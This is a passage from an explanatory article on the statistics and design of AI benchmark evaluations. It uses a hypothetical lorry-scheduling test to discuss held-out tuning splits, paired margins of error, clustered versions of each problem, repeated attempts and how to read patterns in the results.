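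Fixed settings can differ between models. The Network says that the scoring should always be the same, but that the best prompt may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 depending on the harness, which is a good reason to report results for both a common set-up and the best one found.

Anyone who tunes a prompt needs to tune it on problems that are kept out of the reported result. The Network calls failing to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests using two to five items for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning, and 20% to 30% for the reported result, but notes that the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages. For a graded test, this split seems to set aside too many problems for tuning. A company with 500 seeds would have only 100 to 150 left for the result, when 50 might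 be enough for tuning. All versions of a seed must go into the same group, or the evaluator will tune the prompt on near copies of the final test problems.

### A loss of five points

Suppose the model solves 80 of 100 seeds but only 75 of the equally hard versions. Ten seeds went from right to wrong and five from wrong to right. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends working out the margin of error from such item-by-item differences. Miller, who works at Anthropic, mainly discusses two models answering the same questions, but the method also suits one model answering two versions. For answers that are simply right or wrong, the 95% margin is approximately

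margin = 1.96 × √(L + G − (L − G)²/n) / n,

where L is the number of items lost, G the number gained and n the number of seeds. Here it is 1.96 × √(15 − 0.25) / 100, or about 7.5 points. The change is therefore −5 points, with an interval from about −12.5 to +2.5. The edit may have made no difference, or it may have cost the model 12 points.

With 1,000 seeds and the same proportions, the model would lose 100 items and gain 50. The interval would then run from about −7.4 to −2.6 percentage points, and chance would no longer be a good explanation for the drop.

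Pairing makes the estimate more precise because some seeds are hard in every version. If the evaluator treated the 80% and the 75% as results from two unrelated sets of 100 problems, the margin would be 11.6 points instead of 7.5.

Some of the 15 changed results might have changed without any edit. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each seed, two runs on the same text will give different results for about 32 seeds in 100. The evaluator should run the unedited seeds twice and count how many results change. If 15 change between those runs, the 15 changes after the edit are not unusual.

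It is better to work out how many seeds a test needs before writing them. If an edit lowers the model's true score by five points and changes the result on 15% of items, the evaluator needs about 460 seeds for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Miller's example, which compares two models that differ by three points, needs 969 questions.

The claim that the model succeeds at least 90% of the time needs a margin of error too. A score of 93% on 100 seeds has a margin of about five points, so the true rate could be 88%. On 500 seeds, the lower end would be just under 91%. NIST points out that these margins apply to the wider population of similar questions. The margin is narrower for performance on this particular set alone, but the warehouse needs the wider one because it will have new lorries every day.

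### Fifty versions of the same problem

Extra versions of a seed add little to the effective sample size if the model tends to solve either all of them or none. Suppose an evaluator writes 50 versions of each of 100 seeds, and the model solves every version of 80 seeds and no version of the other 20. A formula that treats the 5,000 answers as independent gives a margin of error of 1.1 points around the 80% score. The true margin is 7.8 points, the same as for 100 answers, because the other 49 versions of each seed add no information.

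Real results usually lie between these extremes. Miller analysed MGSM, a test of 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages. Accounting for the link between translations of the same problem nearly doubled the standard error, from 0.86 to 1.62 points, so the 2,500 answers gave about as much information as 700 independent ones. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the same kind of adjustment tripled the standard error.

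The simplest remedy is to average a seed's results over all its versions of one kind, compare that average with the result on the original, and calculate the margin from the 100 differences. The mixed-effects regression that Długosz and colleagues applied to the Apple study deals with the same problem.

Repeated attempts at one item need the same treatment, and they reduce the margin of error less than new seeds do. Suppose a model's chances on different items are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and the test can include 1,000 answers. One attempt at each of 1,000 seeds gives a margin of about 3.1 points on the average score, while five attempts at each of 200 seeds give about 4.7.

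But single attempts can't show how consistent the model is on each problem. In NIST's report, a group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of questions, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies, but their results on each question varied less between attempts for the tables. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers recommend repeated runs for this reason, and use five per task in their own work. A warehouse that relies on the model every morning will care about both the average and pass^5, the chance that all five attempts succeed.

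Miller advises against lowering the randomness in a model's word choice just to get steadier results. A model that solves a problem on 60% of attempts may then solve it every time or never, so the result would look steadier but be no more accurate.

### What each pattern leaves open

A report should give the results for each type of edit separately. Across all of Golsefid's tests, o4-mini's accuracy fell from 98% on the original problems to 65% at the highest level of severity. Much of that loss came from the questions with impossible premises, of which o4-mini caught only 7% or 8%, so the overall drop doesn't show a general collapse under heavy editing.

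The next table lists five patterns that the lorry test might produce.

| Pattern | Explanations still open | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Flat: similar scores on every version | The model can do the task in this range; the items share a shortcut; they are all too easy | Add harder levels, and new seeds by another writer for which known shortcuts fail |
| Uniform drop: edited versions lose about the same at every level | The new wording or numbers are harder; the model relies on familiar phrasing; the format causes errors | Give both versions to people, change wording and numbers separately, and run the copying task |
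| Steep fall with length | Small slips add up; answers are cut off; the model has no method for long schedules | Raise the output limit, find the first wrong step, and ask for single steps from a given position |
| Scattered failures on easy items | Random slips; faulty items; a narrow gap in ability | Repeat each failed item ten times, have people solve it, and write new versions of those that keep failing |
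| Drop only on solution-changing edits | The model repeats the old method; the new method is harder; the model takes the edit for a mistake | Count answers that fit the old method, and have the model state the rules before solving |

Suppose the model solves 97% of three-lorry problems and 35% of twelve-lorry problems. If most of the failures are answers cut off by the length limit, the evaluator should raise the limit and run the test again. If the model usually assigns the first ten lorries sensibly and then counts one of them twice, it probably has a workable method but loses track. If it can't improve a poor schedule for even four of the lorries, allowing longer answers won't help.

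Test results can also suggest a narrower claim than the one being tested. If the model scores 96% with up to eight lorries and 71% with twelve, the original claim is false, but the model may still be reliable with up to eight. These scores aren't a fair test of that narrower claim, because the evaluator picked eight after seeing them and may have picked a level where the model was lucky. A fresh set of seeds with up to eight lorries would test it fairly.

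Even a very good result on the lorry test supports a claim only about scheduling lorries. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two checks that would help to extend the claim to scheduling in general. First, models that do well on the lorry test should also tend to do well on other scheduling tests, such as hospital rotas. Second, lorry scores should be less closely linked to scores on unrelated tests, such as spelling. If the lorry test ranks models exactly as a spelling test does, it may be measuring little more than each model's overall ability.

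### Where practice falls short

Few published benchmarks come close to this design. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and about half came with any evidence that they measured what they were said to measure. These percentages are rough, because reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately. The papers also date from 2024 or earlier and don't include tests that companies ran without peer review. More recently, Epoch AI complained that evaluators rarely disclose many of the settings that affect scores.

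Official guidance is still in development. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026 on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The Princeton researchers replied that the draft treated repeated attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and asked for repeated runs and reworded tasks to be a basic part of the method. The Network's guidance in July still cited the initial draft. In August, NIST published another draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), for organisations that want to build their own assessments.

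The Network's document is the most detailed of these on prompts, logs and settings, but it doesn't explain how to build a test or interpret the results. Evaluators using a graded test need guidance on both, and have to gather that guidance from research papers.

Cost is the other obstacle. Five versions of 500 seeds, with five attempts at each, come to 12,500 answers. That is affordable for short puzzles but not for software tasks that take an agent hours. The Network calls it an open question what evaluators on a small budget should prioritize. For the lorry test, it would make sense to cut attempts before seeds, and to run the repeated attempts on a random sample of the problems. It would be a mistake to save money by not having people check the problems, because extra attempts won't reveal errors in the answer key.
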